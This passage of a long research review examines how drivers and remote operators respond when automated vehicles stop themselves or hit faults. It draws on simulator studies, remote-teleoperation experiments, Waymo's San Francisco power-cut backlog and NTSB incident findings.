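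A complete block would have prevented all four collisions, because the simulated car never made a mistake. On a real road, it would also prevent drivers from correcting any mistakes the car made. Karakaya concludes that blocking has to cover the steering wheel and both pedals, which requires steering without a mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

In *What Just Happened?*, Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) disabled the controls completely in a driving simulator at the University of Nottingham. Sixteen people took three 8-minute drives in a simulated Level 4 car. The first two drives included routine handovers. On the third, participants were absorbed in a tablet game when the car announced, "You are inattentive, a safe stop will begin in 5 seconds". It then changed lanes and stopped on the hard shoulder. The researchers had not told participants that the car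 could do this.

In interviews afterwards, some participants described surprise or panic, and others anger and frustration. Several felt that they could have driven and should have had the choice. One expected to get control back through a driver's action such as pressing a pedal, and gripped the wheel firmly because they thought the car judged attention by hand contact. But some held back because they realised intervening might make things worse. Participants generally accepted the stop once they understood the reason.

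Cortez and colleagues reported only what people said, so their study does not show how many tried to use the controls or how quickly. But it suggests that a complete block can prevent harmful interventions without persuading drivers that the car is right. The participants did not know about the stop beforehand, and might have objected less if they had.

### Telling the driver which lane is free

A car that cannot block the driver's input may still be able to guide it. Karakaya tested this with 36 people in a fixed-base simulator, using graphics that appeared to lie on the road ahead. All the drivers saw brackets around a stranded vehicle and blue arrows along the car's planned path to the hard shoulder.

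On one of two drives, drivers also saw advice on what to do if they wanted to take over. When the middle lane was free, a green carpet marked it as the lane to use. When a convoy occupied the middle lane, a red line marked it as blocked and the green carpet covered the hard shoulder instead. Drivers had 6.5 seconds to take over before the car began to pull over.

They intervened at least once in 52 of the 71 drives analysed (73%). The first input came after an average of 4.16 seconds when the middle lane was free and 4.03 seconds when it was occupied. The advice did not significantly change how many drivers intervened, but it did affect what they did when the middle lane was occupied:

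| Middle lane occupied | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overtook on the left | 7 | 3 |
| Stopped on the hard shoulder | 1 | 7 |
| Passed along the hard shoulder | 2 | 4 |
| Did not intervene | 25 | 22 |

Among drivers who intervened, the share who went left fell from 70% without advice to 21% with it. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the benefit because more drivers intervened when they had advice. Among all drivers, the share who went left fell from 20% to 8%. Most of those who still went left slowed down, sometimes almost to a stop, and let the convoy pass first.

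Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time for the drivers who intervened and 19% of the time for all drivers, according to Fisher's exact test. Both figures are rough, because the test treats the two drives as if different people had taken part in each.

One collision occurred in 14 interventions with the advice and one in 10 without it, both when a driver pulled into the convoy. Karakaya concludes from these rates that the advice reduced the risk of an accident, but one collision in each condition is too few to support that conclusion.

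More drivers also passed along the hard shoulder when they had advice. Passing there is illegal in Germany and could endanger people who have got out of the stranded vehicle. Two drivers in each condition ran off the shoulder onto the grass. Seven drivers with advice stopped on the shoulder, compared with one driver who had none, which is better evidence for the advice.

Karakaya used these results to propose a protocol for cars in the right-hand lane of a motorway. If the lane to the left is free, the car gives the driver at least 5 seconds to take over and overtake, and then begins to stop. If that lane is occupied, the car begins to stop immediately and, if it can, blocks the driver's input. He tested parts of this protocol but not the whole sequence.

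The 5-second window may be too short, because it is based on the upper confidence limit for the average intervention time rather than on the spread between drivers. When the middle lane was free, intervention times averaged 4.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 seconds. If these times follow a normal distribution, about 23% of the drivers who intervened would have taken more than 5 seconds. Under the protocol, these drivers would find the car already stopping, or their controls blocked.

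### Why some experiments find few interventions

In other experiments, drivers let the car carry on much more often. *Do you trust me?* (2023) reports a Wizard-of-Oz study in which researchers from Virginia Tech and Ford tested 36 people aged 30 to 75. After about two hours on public roads, the car drove onto a test track, where it followed another vehicle at 45 mph until a cardboard box came into view in the lane. About 78 metres from the box, the car began either braking to a stop or swerving around it.

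Only two people intervened, one during the braking and one during the swerve. They pressed the brake pedal 3.0 and 2.3 seconds after the manoeuvre began, and both stopped safely. Of the 34 people with usable video, 22 were looking ahead before the manoeuvre started, so most of those who did not intervene were watching the road. Eleven reached for the steering wheel, including the two who intervened.

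*What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) examined a slower situation. In a simulator in Japan, a conditionally automated car had to pass a stopped vehicle using the oncoming lane of a city street. Twenty-three people each went through this 12 times. The researchers told them that no takeover request would come and that they could intervene if they felt unsafe or disagreed with what the car was doing.

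The table counts each event separately, because a person who experiences 12 events has more chances to intervene than someone who experiences only one.

| Experiment | What the car did | Interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karakaya, 56 people | Stopped in the lane or on the shoulder | 48 of 112 (43%) |
| Karakaya, 36 people | Stopped on the shoulder | 71 of 142 (50%) |
| Muslim and colleagues | Passed a stopped vehicle | 57 of 276 (21%) |
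| *Do you trust me?* | Braked or swerved for a box | 2 of 36 (6%) |

Some of the variation may depend on whether drivers had time to form their own plan. Drivers in Munich heard an announcement several seconds before the car had to stop, while in Virginia the manoeuvre began without a warning. Karakaya also describes a city driving experiment by Feierle and colleagues (2020), in which the car gave drivers only 0.7 seconds to take over before braking very hard, and none of them intervened.

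The type of manoeuvre may matter too. Drivers may object more to being left stranded on a motorway than to an evasive manoeuvre that lets them continue driving. In the Japanese experiment, drivers intervened most often when they thought the car was being too cautious or had missed something. They took over in 34 of 92 events when the car stopped to wait for a distant oncoming vehicle, in 15 of 92 when oncoming vehicles were close, and in 8 of 92 when there were none. Some drivers doubted that the car could detect distant traffic.

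The participants also differed. The Japanese participants were all researchers at the institute that ran the experiment, so they probably knew more about automation than ordinary drivers. The Virginia participants were on average 28 years older than those in the first Munich simulator study, and knew that a person in the back seat had a second set of controls. The Virginia study had only 36 participants, so its results are also compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 19%.

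The Virginia manoeuvres were fairly gentle, with a target of about 0.3 g (3 metres per second squared). *Do you trust me?* cites a simulator study by Becker and colleagues (2022) that tested more urgent braking, after another vehicle cut in very close ahead. Drivers intervened 15.7% to 25.5% of the time, and some interventions led to collisions. Drivers who trusted the automation less were more likely to intervene.

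The two safe interventions in Virginia are weak evidence of how well most people would do. In two simulator experiments by Roche and colleagues (2020, 2022), drivers had to take over during a critical manoeuvre. When the car was braking, they tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily. When it was changing lanes, they tended to leave their lane or hit an obstacle.

### Does knowing about the fallback slow drivers down?

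A driver who knows that the car can stop itself may feel less need to respond quickly, or may not respond at all. In a simulator experiment that Karakaya summarises, Ichinose and colleagues (2022) tested how this knowledge affects takeovers. The car announced roadworks twice in advance and then issued a takeover request with a 10-second time budget. The researchers told only one of the two groups that the car had an automatic fallback, but the car could not stop itself in either group.

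Everyone took over within the 10 seconds. But three of the 14 people who knew about the fallback then hit another vehicle or the roadworks, compared with one of the 14 who did not know about it. Ichinose's team suggests that those who knew were less ready, mentally and physically.

That explanation is plausible, but the difference could easily be chance. If the information made no difference, all 20,475 ways to choose which four of the 28 drivers crash would be equally likely. At least three of the four crashes would fall in the informed group in 6,097 of them (29.8%). A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would therefore occur about 60% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.60).

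The result does not show that the information was harmless either. If the true crash rates were 21% and 7%, researchers would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Ichinose's team changed what drivers knew but not what the car could do. The Munich experiments changed the driver's controls and the display, but the car could always stop itself. None of the experiments described here compared the same fault and alert in otherwise identical cars with and without an automatic fallback. They therefore leave several claims about response time untested:

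- that drivers look up or take over later when the car has a fallback
- that a fallback increases the number of very slow responses, even if the average hardly changes
- that drivers respond more slowly after months of seeing the car stop safely

The Munich intervention times of about 6 and 4 seconds cannot fill this gap. They are longer than the 2.72-second average in the Zhang meta-analysis, but the Munich drivers heard a 3-second announcement and did not have to take over. The times also exclude stops in which drivers chose not to intervene, which made up 64 of the 112 stops in the first simulator experiment.

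Drivers in the second Munich experiment acted about 2 seconds sooner than those in the first, although the car waited 3.5 seconds longer before starting its manoeuvre. The display, the simulator's motion and the distance to the obstacle also differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear whether the extra time caused the earlier response. In the Gold experiment, by contrast, drivers acted sooner when they had less time.

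A direct test could randomly assign drivers to cars with or without an automatic stop, and separately vary whether they know if their car has one. It would have to record how many drivers never respond, as well as the response times of those who do. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, an 80% chance of detecting a half-second difference between two groups would require about 140 people in each.

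### Stopping and setting off again in traffic

An automatic stop can also put other drivers at risk. In his fourth study, Karakaya had 35 people drive manually in a fixed-base simulator, either behind an automated car or in the lane beside it. When the automated car reached an obstacle, it stopped in its lane, stopped on the hard shoulder or swerved left. The swerve imitated how drivers had intervened in the earlier experiments.

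How well each person coped was judged by comparing their driving with their own earlier driving in one easy and one critical situation. People coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder, next best when it swerved left, and worst when it stopped in its lane.

On a road without a hard shoulder, stopping in the lane prevents a collision with traffic alongside, but it is the hardest manoeuvre for surrounding drivers to handle. Karakaya still recommends it when the lane to the left is occupied, because he gives priority to avoiding an immediate collision.

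The driver of the stopped car then has to rejoin the traffic. In the first simulator experiment, nearly all the drivers who had let the car stop in its lane then pulled into the middle lane. Even drivers whose car had stopped on the hard shoulder crossed two lanes to avoid driving along it. In the second experiment, drivers also used the middle lane, overtaking the stranded vehicle at low speed.

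Pulling out from a standstill requires a large gap. A car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to reach 108 km/h. A car approaching at that speed covers 450 metres in the same time, so it has to be more than 225 metres behind at the start, or its driver has to brake or change lanes.

Karakaya considers it less risky to pass the obstacle slowly along the hard shoulder, if the shoulder is clear, and recommends that the car help the driver rejoin traffic. Under Regulation 157, the automation has already switched off by then, so the driver has to judge the gap and pull out manually.

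## How do remote operators notice faults, and how soon can they act?

After a car stops itself, a driver on board can look around and pull out again. If nobody is in the driving seat, a remote operator may have to do this using video sent from the car's cameras over a mobile network. Some remote operators watch a vehicle continuously and already know what it is doing. Others join only when a vehicle sends a request for help, and must first make sense of an unfamiliar scene.

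### What a remote operator lacks

A remote operator may not feel the car brake, lean or climb, or hear horns and sirens, as a driver inside it would. *Understanding teleoperation* (Nick, Damm and colleagues, 2025) lists the main gaps, drawing on earlier work by Tener and Lanir (2022). The operator cannot feel acceleration or the slope of the road, gets no force back through the controls, may hear nothing from the scene, and has to judge depth from video of limited quality. The article presents a theoretical framework without an experiment, so it identifies where operators might go wrong but not how often they do.

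Remote operators cannot feel the vehicle move, which matters especially for silent failures. When a faulty brake pulls the vehicle to one side, they can only see the drift on a screen. If the vehicle brakes hard while an operator is looking at another screen, nothing prompts them to look back unless an alert sounds.

Speed and distance are harder to judge on a screen. If the display shows the scene at half its natural size, the vehicle ahead fills half the visual angle, and that angle grows half as fast. The ratio of the angle to its growth rate, tau, stays the same, so an operator could in principle still judge the time to collision, but the growth is harder to see. In the earlier example with a closing speed of 5 metres per second, a driver sees the image grow at 0.01 radians per second at 30 metres. On the half-size display, the image reaches that rate only at 21 metres, about 1.8 seconds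 later.

A limited view also restricts what the operator can safely do. An operator who cannot see whether the next lane is clear may have to brake or wait where a driver in the car would have steered around an obstacle.

### Seeing the road late

Video delay is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. The vehicle has to compress the video and send it over the network, and the operator's computer has to decompress and display it. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 2.8 metres during a 0.2-second delay.

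The delay also shortens the time left to act. If the picture is half a second old and shows a time to collision of 4 seconds, the real figure is 3.5 seconds, and the operator's command still has to travel back to the vehicle. The delay makes steering harder too, because an operator who turns the wheel and sees no effect may turn it further, then have to correct.

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested remote driving with 25 people in a fixed-base simulator in Munich. Each participant drove five times, past hazards such as a rolling obstacle, pedestrians and roadworks. Even in the best condition, 0.41 seconds passed between turning the wheel and seeing the result. In the other four drives, the researchers added 0.1 or 0.3 seconds of delay and reduced the video data rate from 9,000 to 2,000 or 500 kilobits per second.

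With the longer added delay, drivers reversed the direction of their steering significantly more often. They also crashed 2.3 times as often as with the shorter delay, which had about 0.28 crashes per drive, but this increase was not significant. Its 95% interval runs from 31% fewer crashes to more than seven times as many. Average speed hardly dropped as long as the picture stayed reasonably good. With 0.3 seconds of added delay and the 2,000-kilobit video, it was within 2 km/h of the speed in the best condition.

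We can learn little from the experiment about fast connections, because even its best condition was slow. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a remote driving system that achieved a total delay of 0.15 to 0.20 seconds over a 4G network. They also cite an experiment by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) in which a delay of 0.15 seconds did not significantly impair driving, but 0.3 seconds clearly did, particularly on a course of cones. At low speed in simple situations, drivers often coped with the 0.3-second delay.

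Poor picture quality can also slow the operator's reactions. In a study by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which the Munich paper summarises, heavy compression significantly lengthened reaction times. Participants noticed the loss of quality at a milder level of compression, at which their reactions had not yet slowed measurably. An operator's complaint about the picture may therefore be a useful early warning of slower reactions.

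Trautmannsheimer's team suggests monitoring operators' heart rates to detect overload before they make mistakes. The evidence for this is doubtful because heart rate and the interval between heartbeats both increase with delay in the paper's results table, although a faster pulse should mean shorter intervals.

### Watching the vehicle or reading beside the screen

*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (Shuo Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly remote drivers respond to a real vehicle. A 40-tonne electric truck drove itself between a logistics company and the Nissan plant in north-east England. At some points on the route, it prompted the remote driver for a "go" or "no go" decision. At others, it could stop and signal the remote driver to take over. A safety driver sat in the truck and talked to the remote driver over a headset.

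The remote drivers worked in two ways. In one condition they watched the screens continuously with their hands off the wheel, and in the other they read from a handheld tablet until the truck needed them. The average times, measured from the request, were:

| Response | Watching | Reading | Added by reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First movement or spoken reply | 2.9 s | 8.2 s | 5.3 s |
| Decision made or remote driving started | 6.1 s | 10.3 s | 4.2 s |

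A vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 74 metres in 5.3 seconds, more than 25 times as far as it does during 0.2 seconds of video delay. Distraction could therefore delay an operator's response far more than a slow network could. The 74 metres is only an illustration, however, because the truck stopped before it issued a takeover request.

Reading mostly delayed the start of the response. After their first movement, the readers took about 2.1 seconds to decide, while the watchers took 3.2 seconds. The readers may have looked over the screens before putting the tablet down.

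The 5.3-second delay is about four times the 1.33 seconds that a handheld device added in the Zhang meta-analysis of drivers in cars. Part of the gap may arise because a remote driver has little reason to hurry when the truck is stationary, and part may come from the sample. The Newcastle researchers do not give the number of drivers in their account of the method, and they acknowledge that few trained remote drivers were available. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact figure may not apply to other operators.

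In real operations, another vehicle may distract the remote driver. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) reports that the researchers expect one remote driver to oversee several driverless trucks. Overseeing a second truck might delay the driver's response to the first, as reading did, but the experiment did not test this.

### Joining an unfamiliar scene

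A remote assistant may receive a request from a vehicle they have not been watching, on a street they have never seen. They have to find out why the vehicle stopped before they can choose an action. In the Newcastle study, even the distracted drivers already knew the truck and its route.

Nick, Käppler and Deml (2026), in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, timed how long people need to resolve such requests. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 18 people aged 19 to 35 accepted requests from a simulated vehicle, watched video of a real road, and entered a solution with a touch pen. The six situations included junctions, narrow streets and roadworks. Everyone tried three ways of helping:

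- Classifying the obstacle as a moving object, a static object or free space took 28.1 seconds on average.
- Drawing a path around it took 33.6 seconds.
- Tapping a series of waypoints took 36.3 seconds.

The differences were not significant. These times run from accepting the request to submitting the solution, so they include understanding the scene and entering the answer. Choosing one of three buttons should take only a moment, so participants probably spent most of the 28 seconds for classification watching and deciding. They may also have waited to see how the traffic in the video would develop.

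The averages could be shorter than the time an operator would need when first encountering a difficult scene. Each person saw the same six situations with every method, and their times fell over the session. Some videos, especially those with road users such as pedestrians or cyclists, took longer the first time. Participants also expected the next request within seconds, and the measured times exclude the interval between the alert and its acceptance. But trained operators with a better display might be faster.

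All 18 participants rated the front camera 7 out of 7 for relevance. The side mirrors averaged 5 each, and the map averaged 1.7. These ratings suggest that operators rely mainly on the view ahead, although participants had little reason to consult the dashboard because much of its information never changed.

To measure understanding separately, researchers need to record when it is complete. In the method described in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), a sound announces that up to three vehicles or drones are approaching. Participants press a key when they feel sure of the situation, then report how many there were, where they were and in what order they came. The same method could show how much of the half minute in Karlsruhe was spent understanding the situation. In Lu's earlier experiment, people had to watch clips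 of traffic for 7 to 12 seconds before their counts of the cars stopped improving, and a remote assistant has to understand more than the number of cars.

### One person watching several vehicles

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, examined how people watching several vehicles at once decide whether one needs help. At Coventry University, 24 people each monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes per fleet. Each vehicle was a video on a shared 50-inch screen. Participants only had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and assign it to an imaginary colleague. They did not drive or advise the vehicles.

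A vehicle had a problem about once every 10 minutes. It also stopped for ordinary reasons, such as traffic lights or passengers getting out. When it stopped, a timer appeared with a message giving the reason. The video's border was green while the vehicle was moving and turned amber after 10 seconds at a standstill. Amber meant that the stop was probably temporary, and red meant that the vehicle might be unable to continue.

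In each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for one vehicle's final stop. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not, and both increases were statistically significant. The researchers had expected participants to miss more problems without it.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a bias towards action. A stationary vehicle makes operators feel they should do something, and the amber border may reassure them that the vehicle has detected its situation. A simpler possibility is that participants mistook a display inconsistency for a fault. If the border stayed green, it indicated that the vehicle was moving while the video and timer showed that it was not, and participants could reasonably have read that as a fault. The stop without an alert was also always the vehicle's last stop in the trial, so the order may have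 influenced the result.

### Missed problems and needless interventions

The Coventry result shows why researchers have to count both missed problems and needless interventions. Without the alert, participants responded to more of the stops that called for help, but they also intervened needlessly more often. This suggests that they became readier to intervene in general, without getting better at recognising which vehicles were stuck. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates how much evidence a person requires before acting from how well they can tell a real problem from a harmless one.

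The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). Stops to pick up or drop off passengers, which lasted 45 seconds on average, accounted for 54% of all needless interventions. Participants could not see the passengers' progress, and one said they gradually became convinced that such a stop was a malfunction. Several suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or sending more frequent messages.

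The vehicle's own message had the most influence on whether participants intervened. They intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on the message works well as long as the vehicle detects its own problem. But the problems in the experiment included vehicles that stopped without giving a reason or stayed put after a light turned green, so the 94% may include some vehicles that needed help and did not get it.

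Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is behaving as expected and send no message when it is unsure. An operator would then have to notice a missing message, which could be difficult with nine vehicles on the screen. Drivers similarly find it hard to notice that a car has not slowed down.

All the events in this experiment were stops, so it does not show whether a remote operator would notice a moving vehicle doing something wrong. An operator who looks at nine videos in turn, for one second each, returns to each vehicle roughly every 9 seconds. In the Leeds steering experiment, three of the four faults whose averages appear in the earlier table would have taken the car off the road in less than 9 seconds. The operator might notice a sudden swerve while looking at another video, but a slow drift is easier to miss.

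### How many vehicles one operator can help

The time an operator spends helping vehicles limits fleet size separately from the number of vehicles they can watch. If each vehicle needs help every 10 minutes, as in the Coventry experiment, and each case takes 30 seconds, as in Karlsruhe, one vehicle takes up 5% of an operator's time. Nine vehicles take up 45%, and 20 take up all of it. Because requests arrive at irregular intervals, vehicles would have to wait for help even in fleets well below 20.

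Commercial fleets depend on vehicles asking for help much less often. In March 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each request took 30 seconds to handle, all 70 assistants would be fully occupied once the average vehicle asked for help every 21 minutes. A simple yes-or-no question may take much less time.

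How often remote staff actually intervene is not public. Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, for this number, and none would disclose it, according to the office's 2026 report. Without it, nobody outside the companies can tell how close the staff are to their limit on an ordinary day.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a surge of requests, which created a backlog. Some vehicles waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo suspended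 its service in the area and directed the vehicles to pull over and park.

A backlog can grow quickly even when the staff can handle normal demand. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After 10 minutes, 600 vehicles are waiting, and the last in line will wait more than 4 minutes. These numbers are only an illustration, since Waymo gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays.

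No individual assistant could solve the problem by responding faster. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each one separately.

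The power cut also affected mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that vehicles which lose contact with their remote staff could block emergency routes after an earthquake or fire. In its own account, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much the network problems contributed.

Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Fewer requests should shorten queues, but they also give a person fewer chances to stop a vehicle from making a mistake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who argues that the incident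 shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

### When the remote answer is wrong

A prompt answer can also be dangerous. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The vehicle then drove past the bus, whose red lights were flashing and whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

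The automation had stopped correctly and sent the remote assistant the right question, but the assistant answered it wrongly. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain why. The assistant may have had a poor view or not looked for long enough. Several human drivers had also passed the bus before the assistant replied, which could have made the road look open. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally.

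Remote operators can answer a yes-or-no question quickly, but they can also easily choose the wrong answer by mistake, and the vehicle has little information to check it against. When the answer contradicts the vehicle's sensor data, the vehicle could wait for a second operator's answer, though this would lengthen the queue of requests at busy times.

Remote staff can be more useful once the immediate danger has passed. In another case the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The vehicle stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. In the Cruise collision, by contrast, the vehicle began to pull over automatically while the victim was underneath it.

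### Why the vehicle must reach safety alone

A remote operator is too slow to be the only protection against a nearby hazard. At 50 km/h, a vehicle reaches an obstacle 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds. Attentive drivers in the Newcastle study took that long to make their first movement or reply, before they had made a decision. An operator who was not already watching would still be looking at the camera images when the vehicle reached the obstacle.

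The operator may also be busy with another vehicle, or the link may fail. The vehicle then has to detect the problem and stop without instructions. Braking to a stop from 50 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres.

Remote driving adds a difficulty because the vehicle relies on a constant stream of commands and needs a rule for how long to wait when they stop arriving. At about 50 km/h, it travels another 7 metres before braking if it waits half a second, and 28 metres if it waits 2 seconds. A shorter wait reduces the distance it travels with nobody in control, but causes more needless stops in traffic during brief network interruptions.

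The vehicle may not be able to choose a good stopping place either. Remote assistance requires working automation, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out. So a person might be driving remotely because the automation has failed. If the connection then breaks, the vehicle may only be able to brake in its lane. The paper therefore ties the conditions in which remote operation is acceptable to the minimal-risk manoeuvres the vehicle can perform.

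This leaves the operator with tasks that can wait half a minute or more, such as finding out why the vehicle stopped, speaking to passengers, calling for help, and judging whether it is safe to move. These tasks are still somewhat urgent, since the stopped vehicle may be blocking an ambulance even if its passengers are safe.

### The case for remote driving and the critics' reply

Advice from remote staff is not always enough to get a stopped vehicle moving. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which police or firefighters had to contact remote staff or disable the automation themselves, which took them away from more important work. A remote driver could move the vehicle instead. In one of the Munich scenarios, a motorway is blocked and the only way forward is a detour on roads where the vehicle's automation does not work, so the vehicle could not follow a suggested path by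 itself.

Supporters can also point to working services. *When Stopping Fails* describes remote drivers who use a steering wheel, pedals, a 360-degree camera view and a headset that relays sounds from outside the vehicle. This equipment restores some of what a driver in the vehicle would see and hear, but not the feeling of motion. Practice also seems to help. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on city streets in Las Vegas and found that drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. Safety drivers were on board, so the results do not show how remote drivers would manage alone.

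Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* that a remote operator cannot simply replace a person in the vehicle because the job is fundamentally different. Remote operators work with delayed images and unreliable links, and their attention is often divided, so they understand the scene less well and have less chance to intervene in time. Yet some commercial plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. If problems occurred at the rate seen in the Coventry experiment and each took 30 seconds to handle, 30 vehicles would need one and a half operators just to respond to them.

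Bogg and colleagues want companies and regulators to ask when remote operation is appropriate, and to limit or avoid the roles that people cannot perform well. The experiments support distinguishing between roles in this way. An operator moving a stationary vehicle slowly past an obstacle has time to look, and at walking pace the vehicle travels only a little way during a short video delay. But taking over a moving vehicle seconds before a collision requires faster responses than any of these studies found.

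Remote driving also saves less labour than remote assistance. A remote driver must attend to one vehicle for as long as it is moving, while an assistant can answer a question and turn to the next request. A 10-minute detour occupies a remote driver for as long as 20 half-minute requests would occupy an assistant. A company that plans to use remote driving often would need far more staff than it would estimate from the number of requests alone.

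Companies currently decide for themselves how much delay is acceptable. Axios reports that the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey differed in network delay, response times and staff qualifications. A delay limit that is reasonable for parking may be unsafe at main-road speeds.

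## Do the laboratory findings hold on real roads?

Most of the evidence on how drivers respond comes from simulators and closed tracks. On public roads, researchers have tested small groups of volunteers, recorded everyday driving and investigated crashes. Volunteers tend to be alert, recordings of takeovers include only drivers who acted, and crash files mostly cover drivers who acted too late or not at all.

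### Simulator times and road times

Drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator because a crash cannot hurt them, or faster because they know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen.

The few direct comparisons suggest that simulators overestimate takeover times. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road experiment by Eriksson and colleagues (2017) in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. They also cite two other road studies in which drivers got faster over several rides, as drivers do with practice in simulators. But researchers can rarely stage an emergency in real traffic, so these results apply mainly to routine takeover requests.

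The simulator finding that drivers need time to recover after taking over also seems to hold on real roads. In a study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), cited by Bazilinskyy's team, drivers took at least 15 seconds to start watching the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving.

A simulator can show the correct direction of an effect (relative validity) without reproducing the times measured on the road (absolute validity). The road studies support the direction of the practice effect, but not the exact times. Even two simulators can produce different results, as they did in the UK government experiments.

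### Takeovers in everyday driving

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of driver assistance switching off, from 364 drivers of 99 car models. Most came from North America. The cars carried equipment running software based on openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. In about two-thirds of the recordings, this software only logged data while the manufacturer's own system controlled the car. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane.

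In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. Drivers often switch it off by pressing the brake, so these recordings don't provide a takeover time to compare with the 2.72-second simulator average. Most drivers also probably acted without a request, and the equipment could not record when they noticed a problem.

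The danger often grew after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

This does not mean that the drivers responded badly. With a gap s and a closing speed c, time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

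c² / s

For a car closing at 10 metres per second from 40 metres away, this is 2.5 metres per second squared. But if the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, braking at half that rate is just enough to avoid a collision, although the time to collision will fall throughout the manoeuvre.

The recordings confirm the simulator finding that a driver can take control well before the danger is over. Wang and Zhou estimate that the median conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve after the automation switched off, and about a quarter took more than 5 seconds.

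Data from real roads also support the looming models. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to drivers' braking after takeovers, then used it to predict how fast the image of the vehicle ahead should have been growing beforehand. Each additional 0.01 per second by which looming, measured as inverse time to collision, exceeded the prediction was associated with about 20% higher odds that the automation would switch off in the next quarter of a second. This would be expected if drivers compare the car's braking with how they would brake themselves. But including this measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, and Wang and Zhou did not measure what individual drivers expected.

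Silent failures may also be fairly common among dangerous takeovers. The researchers reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, 323 of which involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible on video, but the logged data omitted it, registered it late or did not match the video. The recordings do not show which component was at fault or whether the manufacturer's system had the same problem as the log.

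Many of the drivers had chosen to share recordings from openpilot equipment, so they probably knew more about driver assistance than most owners. The dataset also contains only takeovers, so it would not include cases where a driver never reacted to a hazard and the automation stayed on.

### Why test drivers are not a sample of the public

Companies that test automated vehicles employ drivers to watch the road and take over. These drivers' response times would not predict an ordinary owner's, because they are paid to watch for faults in unfinished systems. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises with dummy pedestrians, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They had to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The owner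 of a conditionally automated car may be watching a film and may not have received a takeover request for months.

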